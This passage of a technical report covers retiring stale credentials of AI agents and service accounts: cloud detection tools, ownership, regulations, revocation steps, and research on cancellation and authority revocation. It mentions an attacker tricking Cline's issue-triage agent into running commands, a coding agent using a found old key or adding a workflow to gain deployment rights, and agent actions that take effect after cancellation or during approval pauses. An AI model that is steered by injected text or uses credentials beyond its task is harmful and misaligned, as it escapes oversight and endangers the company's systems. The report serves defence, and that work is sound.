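Google Cloud's *Tools to understand service account usage* describes several tools for identifying inactive service accounts. One lists the accounts that have not authenticated in the past 90 days. Another, Activity Analyzer, gives the date on which each account and key was last used, so a company can choose its own threshold for inactivity, such as 30 days. A third, for customers on the more expensive security plans, raises an alert when an account that has been inactive for more than 180 days takes an action.

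Security Hub, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), looks for unused roles, access keys, passwords and individual permissions. According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, it checks each one against 90 days of activity records, and customers cannot change that period. They can look further back in another tool, which shows when an identity last tried to use each service, with records covering at least 400 days in most regions.

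Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, has a recommendation that flags applications unused for more than 90 days. It excludes applications created within that time, as well as all managed identities, which are accounts that Microsoft's cloud maintains for software. The recommendation is named "staleApps" in Microsoft's programming interface, but it detects only inactivity. Microsoft tells administrators to consider whether a flagged application has been deprecated and whether it serves a seasonal function, so a person must still judge whether the application is needed.

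Even the date of last use can mislead. Google Cloud and AWS both count failed requests as activity. If a forgotten scheduled job tries to open a deleted folder every night, its account looks active even though every request fails. An AWS administrator can check the detailed logs to see which requests succeeded. Google Cloud also records activity for a key whenever a system lists an account's keys while trying to authenticate a request, even if the system then uses a different key. A retired key can therefore look active because another key on the same account is in use.

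An identity that is still needed can also look stale, because usage records omit some activity. HMAC keys, one type of key for Google's storage service, generate no authentication activity, so an account could appear unused even if a program reads invoices with its key every night. Activity Analyzer also omits calls to Google services outside Google Cloud, such as Google Workspace, so Google Cloud advises administrators to check a second set of usage figures before they disable anything. Those figures also have an omission, which is requests made with API keys that are attached to service accounts. AWS's last-use records for individual actions cover management operations, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not operations on the data itself, such as reading a file.

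### A stale identity in use looks healthy

Better logging would fix most of those errors. The method's main weakness would remain, because the record of a stale identity that a program still uses looks the same as the record of one the company needs.

Suppose the invoice agent's work has ended, but nobody removed the schedule that starts it at six every morning. The agent keeps logging in, so a rule that flags credentials after 90 days without use never flags its credentials. If the agent had last run on 28 February, the rule would have flagged them on 29 May, about three months after the work ended.

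AWS re-evaluates its findings every 24 hours and automatically resolves a finding when the identity becomes active again, which makes sense for a list of unused access. But suppose an old access key has been on the list for ten days when a coding agent finds it in a file and uses it. The agent's request closes the finding, so the warning disappears just when the key has become dangerous. Google treats renewed activity on a dormant account as suspicious and sends an alert, which is more useful here, but only if the account has been inactive for more than 180 days.

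### The error rates of a 90-day rule

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 non-human identities. Of these, 200 are stale, and the purpose of each stale identity ended more than 90 days ago. The company flags every identity that no program has used in the past 90 days.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Still needed | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

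Of the 230 flagged identities, 150 (65%) are stale. The other 80 are still needed, and might be used for an annual audit, a disaster-recovery drill or a tax return. If the company deleted all 230, it would break the tasks that depend on those 80, and nobody would notice some of the failures until the tasks were next due.

The rule also misses 50 of the 200 stale identities. It flags any identity that has gone unused for 90 days, so programs must have used these 50 within that time. They may well be more dangerous than the 150 it catches, because programs are already acting through them.

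Running the rule every quarter does not help, because the same 50 stale identities will pass each time. A longer threshold would flag fewer of the 80 needed identities but still miss all 50 stale ones. A shorter threshold might catch a few stale identities that are used only every month or two, but it would also flag more identities that the company needs.

The flags also become less reliable as the company removes stale identities. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 identities are stale and the rule performs as before, catching 75% of stale identities and wrongly flagging 10% of needed ones. It now flags 15 stale identities and 98 needed ones, so only 13% of its flags are right. Engineers may stop investigating flags if about seven in eight are false.

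The providers' documents give no real error rates for these tools. To calculate them, a provider would have to know which of its customers' identities were still needed, and the activity logs do not show this.

### Recording a purpose and an end date

Surapani and colleagues recommend recording an owner, a business purpose and a list of permitted tools before an agent receives any credentials. The purpose has to be specific enough for somebody to tell when it has ended. "Finance automation" is too broad for that, whereas "matches supplier invoices with purchase orders for the accounts payable team" clearly ended on 1 March, when the outside firm took over the work. Naming the project, contract or application that the identity serves also helps, because whoever closes that project, contract or application then knows to check the identity.

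The record should also have an end date, on which somebody has to confirm that the identity is still needed. A credential's expiry date, by contrast, stops the credential from working whether or not anybody has checked. The issuer's records may not show when the need should end. In Google Cloud's sample output, for example, all three keys are valid until 31 December 9999.

Even incomplete records would make the 90-day rule considerably more accurate. Suppose the company has accurate, current records for 60% of its 1,000 identities, spread evenly. With these records, it would find about 30 of the 50 stale identities that the rule missed and clear about 48 of the 80 that the rule wrongly flagged. Of the resulting 212 flags, 180 (85%) would be correct, and the company would miss 20 stale identities instead of 50. The even spread is optimistic because neglected identities are probably the least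 likely to have good records.

Surapani and colleagues also suggest giving every identity one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired identity keeps its entry after it loses its access. If its key later turns up in a backup, an engineer can look up what the key was for and when the company stopped needing it.

### Checking which program is calling

A record of an identity's purpose is less useful if the wrong program is using the identity. The support agent from the earlier example could use the retired invoice agent's finance key, and the finance system would log the key's use but not which program used it.

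A service that accepts an ordinary API key can do little to tell whether the identity is still needed, because it cannot distinguish the intended agent from another program that holds the key, as Surapani and colleagues note. Shared keys make this worse because even legitimate requests cannot be traced to one agent. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. In 1Password's survey, 71% of respondents reported gaps in their view of which agents were using credentials, as did half of those who called their company's approach to agents "highly secure".

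A company can start by giving each program its own credential and recording which machine should use it. A request from an unfamiliar network address is then worth investigating. This check doesn't catch a different program using the credential on the same machine, where a developer's coding agent often runs.

Workload identity gives stronger evidence. Under SPIFFE, the issuer verifies properties of the running program before giving it a short-lived credential. The support agent would fail that check if it asked for the invoice agent's identity. But, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, this kind of check establishes that a trusted program is calling and doesn't guarantee what the program will do next.

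The company needs to check both the caller and the recorded purpose because each check catches cases that the other misses. When a scheduler restarts the invoice agent, the caller is the program that the identity was issued to, so only the record of purpose reveals a problem. When the support agent uses the invoice agent's key, checking the caller reveals the problem immediately, even if nobody has updated the record. If a job sends a nightly report to a closed department and the record still lists that report as the job's purpose, neither check finds the problem, and someone who knows that the department has closed has to point it out.

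### The owner of record

The person to ask whether an identity is still needed should be its owner of record, the person or team answerable for it. Technical and business knowledge often belong to different people, and Microsoft's system for agent identities separates the two roles. According to Microsoft, an "owner" manages an agent's settings and credentials, while a "sponsor" understands what the agent is for and can decide whether the company still needs it. The owner is optional, but every agent identity must have at least one sponsor when it is created. For questions about purpose, the sponsor is the owner of record.

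A sponsor may later change jobs or leave. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes an automatic transfer of sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that nobody learns of the transfer unless the company has set up notifications. The agent then keeps its permissions, and the manager does not know they are responsible for it. Elsewhere Microsoft lists the transfer among the tasks that administrators can add to a lifecycle workflow, which suggests that it may depend on the company's settings. Administrators should test what happens when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves.

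An inventory search for identities without an owner will also miss a silently transferred identity, because the manager is listed as its owner even though nobody who knows its purpose is looking after it.

Most older kinds of identity lack even this. Okta says that companies struggle to identify the service accounts, API keys and scripts linked to an employee who has left.

Naming a team instead of a person avoids some of this, because a team usually outlasts its members. Microsoft allows certain groups to act as sponsors, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors. With that many, each may assume another is paying attention, so a team should still name one person to respond when a review is due.

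These reviews are fairly new for agents. In an online Q&A in May, Microsoft (2026) staff said that companies could require sponsors or owners to confirm periodically that their agents were still needed, but that the reviews were handled manually for now. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a preview feature for periodic reconfirmation and a preview policy that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. The inactivity policy has the weakness described above, since an agent that a forgotten schedule keeps running is never inactive. With reconfirmation, sponsors are asked the right question, whether the agent is still needed, but those who are unsure may say yes to be safe.

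Companies also differ on who should answer for an agent. 1Password asked 1,000 respondents who at their company was held accountable in practice for what AI agents did. Atwell reports that 24% named the leadership of the team or department, 19% the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership, 13% the security team and 5% the agent itself. Some of this spread may reflect real differences between the respondents' companies. The answers to a second question are better evidence of disagreement, since 65% thought someone other than the party they had named should be accountable.

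The survey asked about agents' actions, not about who should remove their credentials. But a company that has not decided who is accountable for a running agent has probably not decided who should retire it. Jason Meller of 1Password told Help Net Security that whoever authorised the agent's access should be accountable. That person is also a good choice to judge whether the access is still needed, because they presumably knew why it was granted. The company would still have to name a successor when that person leaves.

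### What official rules require

Official security rules have long required organisations to remove old accounts. Most of these rules tie removal to a person's departure or a period of inactivity, but neither shows that a program's purpose has ended.

| Rule | What it requires | Accounts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, control AC-2 | Notify account managers when an account is no longer required. An enhancement, AC-2(3), adds disabling accounts that have expired, have no associated user, violate policy or have been inactive for a set period. | All types, including service accounts |
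| PCI DSS, requirement 8.2.6 | Remove or disable inactive accounts within 90 days of inactivity. | User accounts |
| PCI DSS, requirement 7.2.5.1 | Periodically review the access of application and system accounts, and confirm that it still suits their function. | Software accounts |
| HIPAA Security Rule, termination procedures | End access to electronic health information when a worker's employment or other arrangement ends. | People's access |
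| NERC CIP-004, access revocation | Remove a dismissed or departing person's remote access within 24 hours. For the most critical systems, also revoke their individual accounts and change shared passwords they know, normally within 30 days. | People's access |

SP 800-53 (revision 5, 2020) is the US government's catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must use. It requires organisations to notify account managers when an account is no longer needed. This requirement comes closest to the definition of staleness because it depends on need, not use. It would apply to the invoice agent on 1 March. However, somebody has to notice that the need has ended, and the organisation sets its own deadlines for notifying account managers and disabling accounts.

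The 90-day rule in PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, would miss the invoice agent if a schedule kept restarting it, as would the cloud providers' tools. The standard's separate requirement to review application and system accounts, mandatory since 31 March 2025, is more useful because the reviewer has to consider what the account is for. Each company uses its own risk analysis to decide how often to do this, so a stale account could last until the next review.

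The health care and electricity rules were written with people in mind. One provision of the 2003 Security Rule under HIPAA, the American law on health information, limits access to "persons or software programs" with the proper rights. But the rule's termination procedures begin when a member of the workforce leaves, so they would not be triggered when the manufacturer retired its invoice agent. The procedures are also "addressable", meaning that an organisation may use an equivalent measure, or in some cases none, if it documents why the standard one would be unreasonable.

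CIP-004, one of NERC's reliability standards for the North American electricity grid, has the strictest deadlines in the table. But those deadlines start when a person leaves, and the remote access it covers is access by people. Its rule on shared passwords can still apply to a software account if a departing engineer knew the password.

None of these rules was written for AI agents. NIST's 2026 draft on agent identity, by Booth and colleagues, sets out five areas of focus, but Otsuka and colleagues observed in April that it gives no guidance on implementation. An agency that applies AC-2 to its agents therefore has to decide for itself whether the account is the agent, each running copy of it, or the tool server that holds its credentials.

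## What does it take to shut an identity down completely?

Even after a company learns that an identity is stale, the identity's credentials can keep working. To shut the identity down completely, the company has to make sure that relying services refuse every credential, that no issuer creates new ones, and that nothing the identity started earlier can still take effect. Deleting the account often achieves only part of this.

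### The procedure in order

For a planned retirement, the work has eight steps:

1. List everything that depends on the identity, such as other programs that share its account and other agents that use its tool server. Anything missing from this list will break later without warning.
2. Block new credentials. An administrator removes the right to create keys for the account, switches off any job that replaces its keys automatically, and takes the account out of the files from which engineers rebuild their systems. Otherwise a job may issue a new key the night after somebody revokes the old one.
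3. Disable the identity in a way that can be undone, and watch for failures. If a forgotten program stops working, the administrator can restore its access within minutes. A deleted account is harder to bring back, because a new account with the same name may lack the old one's roles.
4. Stop the schedules and webhooks that start the agent, and go through its queued work. Other programs hold these, so they can outlast the agent, and some queued work no longer needs the agent's credentials.
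5. Revoke each credential and each delegated grant at its issuer. Disabling an account may leave grants and keys at other companies untouched, and anyone who re-enables the account by mistake would also revive its old keys.
6. Test the old credentials at the relying services, because an issuer's settings page may be wrong or incomplete.
7. Delete the account and the remaining copies of its credentials. This comes late because the tests need a copy of each credential.
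8. Keep a record of what the identity was for, who retired it and when, in case a copy of its key turns up later.

The watch in step 3 reveals only the programs that run during it. A 30-day watch should expose a weekly job, but a job that runs once a year has only about an 8% chance (30/365) of running in that time, so the list of dependants has to include annual jobs. A longer watch adds little security risk, because services already refuse a disabled identity unless it has an access token that hasn't expired.

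Someone should check queued work before the watch ends. If the queue contains payments, someone needs to check it on the first day.

Some services have no way to disable an API key. An administrator may be able to remove the key's permissions instead. Failing that, the company has to revoke the key and be ready to issue a new one if something important breaks.

The company should revoke a leaked credential immediately, without monitoring its use first. Some programs may fail, but an intruder could use the credential in the meantime.

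In the four-state scheme that Surapani and colleagues propose, the identity is suspended during the watch and retired once its access has ended permanently. Besides the end of a service, their triggers for revocation include a completed task, a cancelled workflow, a removed tool, a change of model or prompt, and an abnormal pattern of requests.

### Cline's wrong token, February 2026

Cline makes an AI coding tool and publishes its command-line version through npm, a package registry. Cline's GitHub issues were sorted by an AI agent, which an attacker could trick into running commands and, from there, reach the credentials Cline used to publish releases.

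A security researcher made this flaw public on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials. It replaced its tokens for two stores for editor extensions, but at npm somebody deleted the wrong token, and the exposed one stayed valid. Cline then checked npm's token page for its organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

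On 17 February, eight days after the disclosure, a third party used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. Cline describes OpenClaw as harmless and says nobody accessed user data. The company released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

This is Cline's own account. The public advisory, OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), gives the same times but adds no independent investigation. Neither explains why the exposed token was missing from npm's page.

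The incident is a failed revocation, but it does not clearly involve a stale identity. Cline still published software through npm, so that purpose had not ended. Cline had decided that this token should stop working, but Rizwan does not mention whether any of the company's own jobs still used it after 9 February. The post-mortem also does not include whether the third party used an AI agent to publish the package.

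Cline's staff must now confirm that a credential has been replaced by testing that the old one no longer works and by matching fingerprints. They can no longer rely on a management page alone. A fingerprint is a short value computed from a secret, which lets an engineer check that two copies are the same without displaying either. Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

Under this rule, Cline would probably have found the mistake on 9 February, because a test with the exposed token would have succeeded.

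To test a revocation, an engineer can send a harmless request, such as looking up one purchase order, before and after revoking the credential. Unless the request worked before, its failure afterwards proves nothing. If the service refuses the second request because it does not recognise the credential, the revocation has worked on that service. But if it refuses because the credential lacks permission for that request, the credential may still be valid for others.

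Refresh tokens need more care because testing one means trying to exchange it for a new access token. If the exchange succeeds, the engineer has to revoke the new tokens as well.

### What revoking an OAuth token covers

RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), is the internet standard for revoking OAuth tokens. It lets an application notify the issuer that a token is no longer needed. The issuer then invalidates that token and, "if applicable", other tokens based on the same grant.

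Revoking one token may leave others valid, depending on the issuer and on which token the application submits for revocation. If the application submits a refresh token, the standard recommends that the issuer also revoke the access tokens from the same grant, if it can revoke access tokens. If the application submits an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and the application can use it to get another access token. A company retiring an agent should therefore revoke the refresh token or the whole grant.

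Some issuers cannot revoke access tokens. *Token Revocation*, from the printing service ezeep's documentation, explains that an access token may remain valid for up to an hour after the application revokes its refresh token. ezeep forbids the application from using the access token during that hour, but a thief with a copy could still use it.

One user can also have several grants for the same application. */oauth2/token/revoke*, a page from the identity software company Ping Identity, explains that revoking a refresh token ends all the tokens from its own grant. If the application obtained tokens for the same user under other grants, it has to revoke those separately.

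A proposed OpenID standard for managing grants is stricter. *Expected behavior for grant_management_action=replace* quotes its rule that an issuer revoking a grant must also revoke all refresh tokens based on it and should revoke the access tokens.

RFC 7009 is also a reason to revoke tokens before deleting an agent's configuration, because an application normally has to identify itself to the issuer to revoke a token. If the team has already deleted the agent's OAuth password, it may have to ask each user, or an administrator, to withdraw consent in the provider's settings.

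None of this affects credentials outside OAuth, such as an API key that the agent found in a mailbox.

### What deleting an account through SCIM covers

Companies often manage accounts in outside applications through SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management. When an employee leaves, the company's identity provider can use SCIM to send each connected application a request to close that person's account. Hunt's *System for Cross-domain Identity Management* defines the protocol and describes it as a way to provision and manage identity data, such as user and group records.

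An account record is separate from the access somebody gained through the account. WorkOS, the developer-tools company, points out that SCIM does not specify what happens to sessions, tokens and keys. It adds that most identity providers set a departing user's "active" field to false instead of deleting the user, and that the effect depends on the application.

Even an explicit request to delete an account has different effects in different applications:

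- Canva's *Delete a user* explains that the design service has no SCIM delete operation for users. A company can only set "active" to false.
- StoryChief, a publishing tool, accepts a delete request but treats it as setting "active" to false, according to Claeyssens's *Example: Deactivate and Reactivate Users with SCIM*.
- Drift's *Deprovisioning via SCIM* warns that its delete request really deletes the user, and that the company cannot provision the same user again.

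An administrator who sends a delete request as a reversible first step could therefore undo it at StoryChief but not at Drift.

These rules concern people's accounts, but South describes an experimental draft that would give AI agents their own SCIM record type, with owners and group memberships. He argues that when a company decommissions an agent, it must remove the agent's identity as well as revoke its current credentials. Under his proposal, a request to delete the agent's record would spread to every connected system and remove all the agent's access.

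That would be a clear improvement on closing accounts one at a time. But existing services already handle requests to delete a person differently, so a company would still have to test whether the agent's old credentials work. SCIM also reaches only the applications that a company has connected to it. If somebody created the invoice agent's API key by hand in the finance system, a delete request might never affect it.

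### What each stop signal proves

A team that shuts down an agent receives several messages suggesting that the agent has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains what such messages establish. The table follows that paper's analysis, except for the row on deleted accounts, which is based on how SCIM works.

| Signal | What it proves | What it leaves open |
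|---|---|---|
| The agent's software acknowledges the cancellation | It accepted the request or tried to carry it out | Whether the work, its subtasks or messages already sent can still take effect |
| The process has ended | One process stopped | Remote tasks, credentials, schedules and queues elsewhere |
| The issuer has revoked a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials obtained with it, and work that services have already accepted |
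| The application has deleted or deactivated the account | The account's record has changed | Tokens, keys and sessions that the application treats separately |
| One service has no pending work | That service had nothing waiting when somebody checked | Messages on their way to or from other services |

The last row can mislead even a careful engineer. Suppose one service sends payment orders to another. At 6:00 the engineer checks the receiving service and finds no orders waiting. At 6:01 the sending service sends its last order, which takes two minutes to arrive. At 6:02 the engineer checks the sending service and finds no orders there either. Both checks were correct, but they missed the order that arrives at 6:03 because it was sent after the first check and was still in transit during the second.

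Zhu and Wang solve this by giving every message between services a unique number. The sender records the number, and somebody has to match it to a record showing that the receiver accepted the message, rejected it or let it expire. Counting messages is not enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

### Cancelled agents that finish the job

Cancelling a run is often the first thing a team does to stop an agent. In *Stop Means Stop*, independent researcher Khan (2026) measured how well this works in six open-source agent frameworks. Khan's standard was that once the caller sees that a run has stopped, no further action from that run should take effect.

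Each test was a small program without an AI model. A tool started a slow action, the test cancelled the run or let a deadline pass, and a log recorded whether the action still happened.

| Framework | Did an action take effect after cancellation? | Did an action take effect after the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
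| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes, and the caller learned of the timeout only after the action had finished |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes |

The Python frameworks could report that a run had stopped while one of its threads (parts of a program that run alongside the rest) was still running. When Khan wrote the action so that Python could interrupt it, cancellation worked in all three frameworks tested this way. Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote the tool, which the person cancelling the run may not know.

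The deadline results varied more. LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested the usual workaround. OpenAI's framework avoided the problem in one case because it did not allow a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. An action that regularly checked in with the server received the cancellation and stopped. Without these check-ins, the same action still took effect despite the cancellation, as Temporal's documentation suggests it would.

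The paper's largest numbers concern approval gates, which pause a run until a person approves an action. In experiments with four AI models on LangGraph, an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs because the framework had started it on a parallel branch. Rejecting the action after that could not stop it. The rate ranged from 0 of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. These figures do not measure how often a cancelled run continues. Khan also chose tasks that tend to trigger the fault. On a benchmark written by others, the models never produced the main triggering pattern in 71 comparable batches of actions, although GPT-4o sometimes issued two consequential actions together.

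Some evidence of these faults comes from outside the laboratory. Khan found 13 public reports of stop controls failing, two of them about cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent kept running after the agent was cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex job ran to completion after its user cancelled it or it timed out. The reports don't establish how often the faults occur.

When a team retires an agent, the damage is likely to be limited, and Khan puts it at one unfinished action per cancelled run. But that action could be a payment, so the team should also block the agent at the relying service, which works regardless of what the framework does.

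Khan's own remedy, a separate program called SoundGate, applies the same idea. Every action must pass through it before taking effect. In the 1,200 runs, no action got past it during a pause. This protection works only if there is no other route to the service.

### A payment that needs no credential

Even an agent that has really stopped may have left work for other programs. Zhu and Wang's example of this, a queued message and a reservation, fits the invoice agent well.

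On 28 February the agent approves an invoice for €6,000. The finance system reserves the money and queues a message for its payment program, which is due to pay the supplier on the night of 2 March. On 1 March the team cancels the agent's run and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's API key, and confirms that the process has ended. All three steps have worked, but the payment program still reads the message on the night of 2 March and pays the supplier.

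The payment program uses its own credential, which is current. The finance system checked the agent's key when it accepted the approval on 28 February, and nothing checks the key again. Testing the key on 1 March would not have revealed the payment, because the finance system would have correctly refused the key.

The company may want this payment to go through, since the agent's approval was proper at the time. But nobody knows about the payment, so the supplier may get paid twice if the accounting firm received the same invoice during the handover.

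Shutting down the payment program would prevent this, but it would also stop every payment the accounting firm has approved. Leaving it running would let all the agent's old approvals through. Zhu and Wang therefore tie each piece of work to the authority behind it, so that the company can withdraw the agent's authority without stopping work that rests on the firm's authority.

Suppose the firm has also approved the €6,000 invoice. The payment may go ahead only after the system checks that the firm's authority is current and records it as the basis for this exact payment. Zhu and Wang call this step a rebind. It prevents the company from keeping the agent's old approvals in force merely because they pass through a shared program. If the company's rules require approval from both the agent and the firm, the firm's approval is not enough, and the payment has to stop.

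### Zhu and Wang's three verdicts

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that carries out such a shutdown in two stages. First, the issuer retires the agent's authority so that nobody can extend it or pass it on. Then each relying service installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later action that relies on the retired authority, even one that was already waiting. The service must record any action that gets through between the two stages.

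At the end, the protocol gives one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that nothing on the list of services and queues can still act under the retired authority.
- *Not quiescent* means that something specific still can, such as the queued €6,000 payment.
- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing, for example because a service cannot report what it still has waiting.

If the evidence shows a live payment, the verdict is "not quiescent" even when other evidence is missing. Waiting alone does not change an "indeterminate" verdict to "quiescent". A token's expiry counts as evidence only if the company can rely on both the clock and the stated time limit.

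The third verdict is useful because a checklist with only "done" and "not done" encourages staff to tick "done" when a service doesn't respond. A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't mean that every program has stopped, that the business task is finished, or that anyone has reversed earlier payments.

### The 17-case test and its limits

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases. Seven of these asked whether an action that was already scheduled could still take effect:

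| What the test did | Cases | Did the scheduled action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Also retired the authority, but installed no fence | 1 | Yes |
| Retired the authority and installed a fence | 2 | No |
| Did the same, then restarted the system or tried the action from a process with outdated information | 2 | No |

The timing was the same in the first five of these cases, so the fence, not the timing, stopped the action. Retiring the authority was not enough on its own, just as revoking the invoice agent's key did not stop the payment.

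The other ten cases covered related situations, such as missing evidence, a message in transit, and work with separate authority. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checking program confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately falsified.

These results show that the program follows its design, but they reveal little about real services. The whole test ran locally, without contacting a cloud provider or using a real credential, and the "actions" were entries in a file. The researchers also chose the cases and wrote both programs.

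The broader claim rests on a mathematical proof with demanding assumptions. The company has to list every service and queue that the agent's work can reach, and each service has to record the authority behind each action. The company could not install the fence in a finance system that records only that an invoice is "approved". The proof also does not cover keys missing from the company's inventory, so the protocol cannot make up for a poor one.

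### Retiring the invoice agent's five credentials

The manufacturer can still use much of this without special software. All five credentials served only invoice matching, so the list of dependants should be short. An administrator starts with the deployment token, because anyone who holds it could install a new copy of the agent while the administrator's colleagues are removing the old one.

| Credential | How to end it | Test that should now fail | What else to check |
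|---|---|---|---|
| Key to a cloud service account | Disable the account, then revoke the key and delete the account | Request a new access token with the key | Access tokens issued earlier, until they expire |
| API key | Revoke it in the finance system | Look up one purchase order | Approved invoices that the system has not yet paid |
| Refresh token | Withdraw the employee's consent at the mail provider | Exchange the token for a new access token | The agent's last access token, and any other grants to the same application |
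| Deployment token | Revoke it at the hosting platform | List the agent's installed versions | Copies of the agent that are still running |
| Tool server's token | Revoke it in the supplier database | Look up one supplier, both with the token and through the tool server | Changes to bank details that are waiting for approval |

The employee's mail account stays open. The tool server may also have to stay if another agent depends on it. In that case the company should give the server a new token limited to what that agent needs, and still revoke the old one.

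The administrator also removes the six o'clock schedule and any webhook that could start the agent. Someone in accounts goes through the approved but unpaid invoices with the accounting firm, and they agree which of them will pay each one. This takes a list and a phone call, and it deals with the €6,000 payment even if the finance system has no fence.

The company then repeats the tests after the longest-lived access token should have expired. If the mail provider cannot confirm that the last access token has stopped working, that line of the record should read "indeterminate".

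The final record lists each credential's fingerprint, the date the company stopped needing it, and the date and result of each test, but not the secrets themselves. If an agent ever uses one of these credentials, the company can use the record to show that it had already stopped needing that credential.

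## Can credentials be made to expire when their purpose ends?

Retiring the invoice agent by hand takes five revocations, and each depends on somebody remembering that the credential exists. A credential that expires stops working even if everybody has forgotten it. But somebody has to choose the expiry time in advance, and nobody setting up the agent could have known that the company would hand the agent's work to an accounting firm on 1 March.

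Engineers can bring a credential's expiry closer to the end of its purpose by using tokens that last minutes or hours, tokens that are valid for one run of a program, leases that expire unless renewed, or grants that end when a task ends.

### Short-lived tokens

If someone copies an access token at a random moment in its lifetime, the copy will work for half that lifetime on average. That is 30 minutes for a 60-minute token and 45 days for a 90-day token. Arcade mentions 15 minutes as a possible lifetime for the access tokens that agents use with MCP servers, which would reduce the average to seven and a half minutes.

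Short lifetimes help most with copies of a credential that go unnoticed for a long time. A one-hour token in last week's log or backup has already expired. If the leaked credentials that GitGuardian retested had all been one-hour tokens, none would still have worked.

This protection covers only the access token. A thief who copies the refresh token or the private key can use it to get new access tokens, and an intruder who stays on the machine can copy each new token as it arrives.

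An agent can also do a lot in an hour. In an example from South, one instruction to reallocate an advertising budget leads to hundreds of requests within seconds. At ten requests a second, a copied token with 30 minutes left could be used for 18,000 requests. South considers expiry by time "ill-suited" to such agents and suggests also limiting the number of operations. A token limited to 40 approvals can't approve more than 40 invoices, even if it is revoked late. But if the invoice agent had used 15 approvals by 1 March, it could still approve 25 more invoices.

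Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, blames long-lived tokens for a large theft in 2025. Attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft Drift, a marketing platform whose AI chat agent connected to customers' Salesforce and Google Workspace accounts, and used them to get into more than 700 organisations. Shorter lifetimes would have limited the damage, provided the attackers could not renew the tokens. Kolhe, who works on Okta's products for AI agents, calls the tokens "forgotten" but gives no evidence that any customer had stopped using the integration, so it is unclear whether any were stale. Kolhe also does not report that an AI agent used the stolen tokens.

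### A token for each run

A hosting platform that accepts a deployment token will install software for anyone who has a copy. With workload identity, the build job instead proves what it is and receives a token for that run:

1. An administrator creates a rule on the hosting platform that lets a particular workflow in a particular code repository install new versions of the invoice agent.
2. When the job starts, the build service gives it a signed statement naming the repository, the workflow and the run.
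3. The job sends this statement to the hosting platform, which checks the signature and compares the names with its rule.
4. If they match, the platform issues a token that works for a few minutes.
5. The job installs the software and ends. The token expires soon afterwards.

The pipeline's settings no longer contain a long-lived secret, which is the advantage Cline gained when it moved to per-run publishing tokens.

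SPIFFE does something similar for programs that run continuously. Its companion software, SPIRE, gives each program a short-lived identity document and replaces it automatically. Otsuka and colleagues note that this method can tell apart copies of the same agent configuration, which may run in the thousands at once. They assessed ten standards and guidance documents and rated only SPIFFE, together with a related internet standards effort, as ready for production, but they note that it covers identity and not authorization.

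SPIFFE also depends on control of the machines. South explains that the issuer must know the infrastructure to verify a program running on it, so a supplier cannot easily check an agent that runs inside another company.

If the team deletes the build job, nobody has a secret to revoke, but the rule from step 1 remains on the hosting platform. A coding agent with permission to change the repository could later add a workflow that matches the rule.

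### 8,760 renewals a year

Suppose the company had given the invoice agent one-hour tokens, and a forgotten scheduler keeps the agent running after 1 March. Every hour the agent requests a new token, and the issuer grants it because the agent is genuine and its permission to request tokens is still on record. In a year this happens 24 × 365 = 8,760 times. The agent keeps its authority all year, even though each token expires after an hour. With 15-minute tokens, it would renew 35,040 times and have the same authority.

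The standing right to obtain tokens is what has gone stale here. If an administrator withdraws that right on 1 March, the agent loses access within an hour, but otherwise it keeps its access however short-lived its tokens are. Each renewal keeps the same actions in A (what the agent can do), and nobody checks whether they are still in J (what a current purpose justifies).

The standing right takes a different form for each of the invoice agent's credentials:

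| Old credential | Short-lived replacement | What somebody must still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Key to a cloud service account | A token for the agent's verified process | The rule that lets this process use the account |
| API key | None, if the finance system offers only fixed keys | The key itself |
| Refresh token | It already yields short-lived access tokens | The employee's consent |
| Deployment token | A token for each run of the build job | The hosting platform's rule |
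| Tool server's token | A database login that lasts an hour | The tool server's right to request logins |

The company can also put an end date on the standing right. Suppose an administrator approves the invoice agent for 90 days on 1 January. Its access then ends on 1 April, 31 days after its purpose ended, even if the scheduler is still running. If purposes end at random times, a 90-day approval leaves an agent with stale access for 45 days on average.

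To reduce that average to one day, somebody would have to reapprove every agent every two days, or about 180 times a year. South warns that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without reviewing them. If every request is approved this way, an end date is no better than automatic renewal.

### Leases and heartbeats

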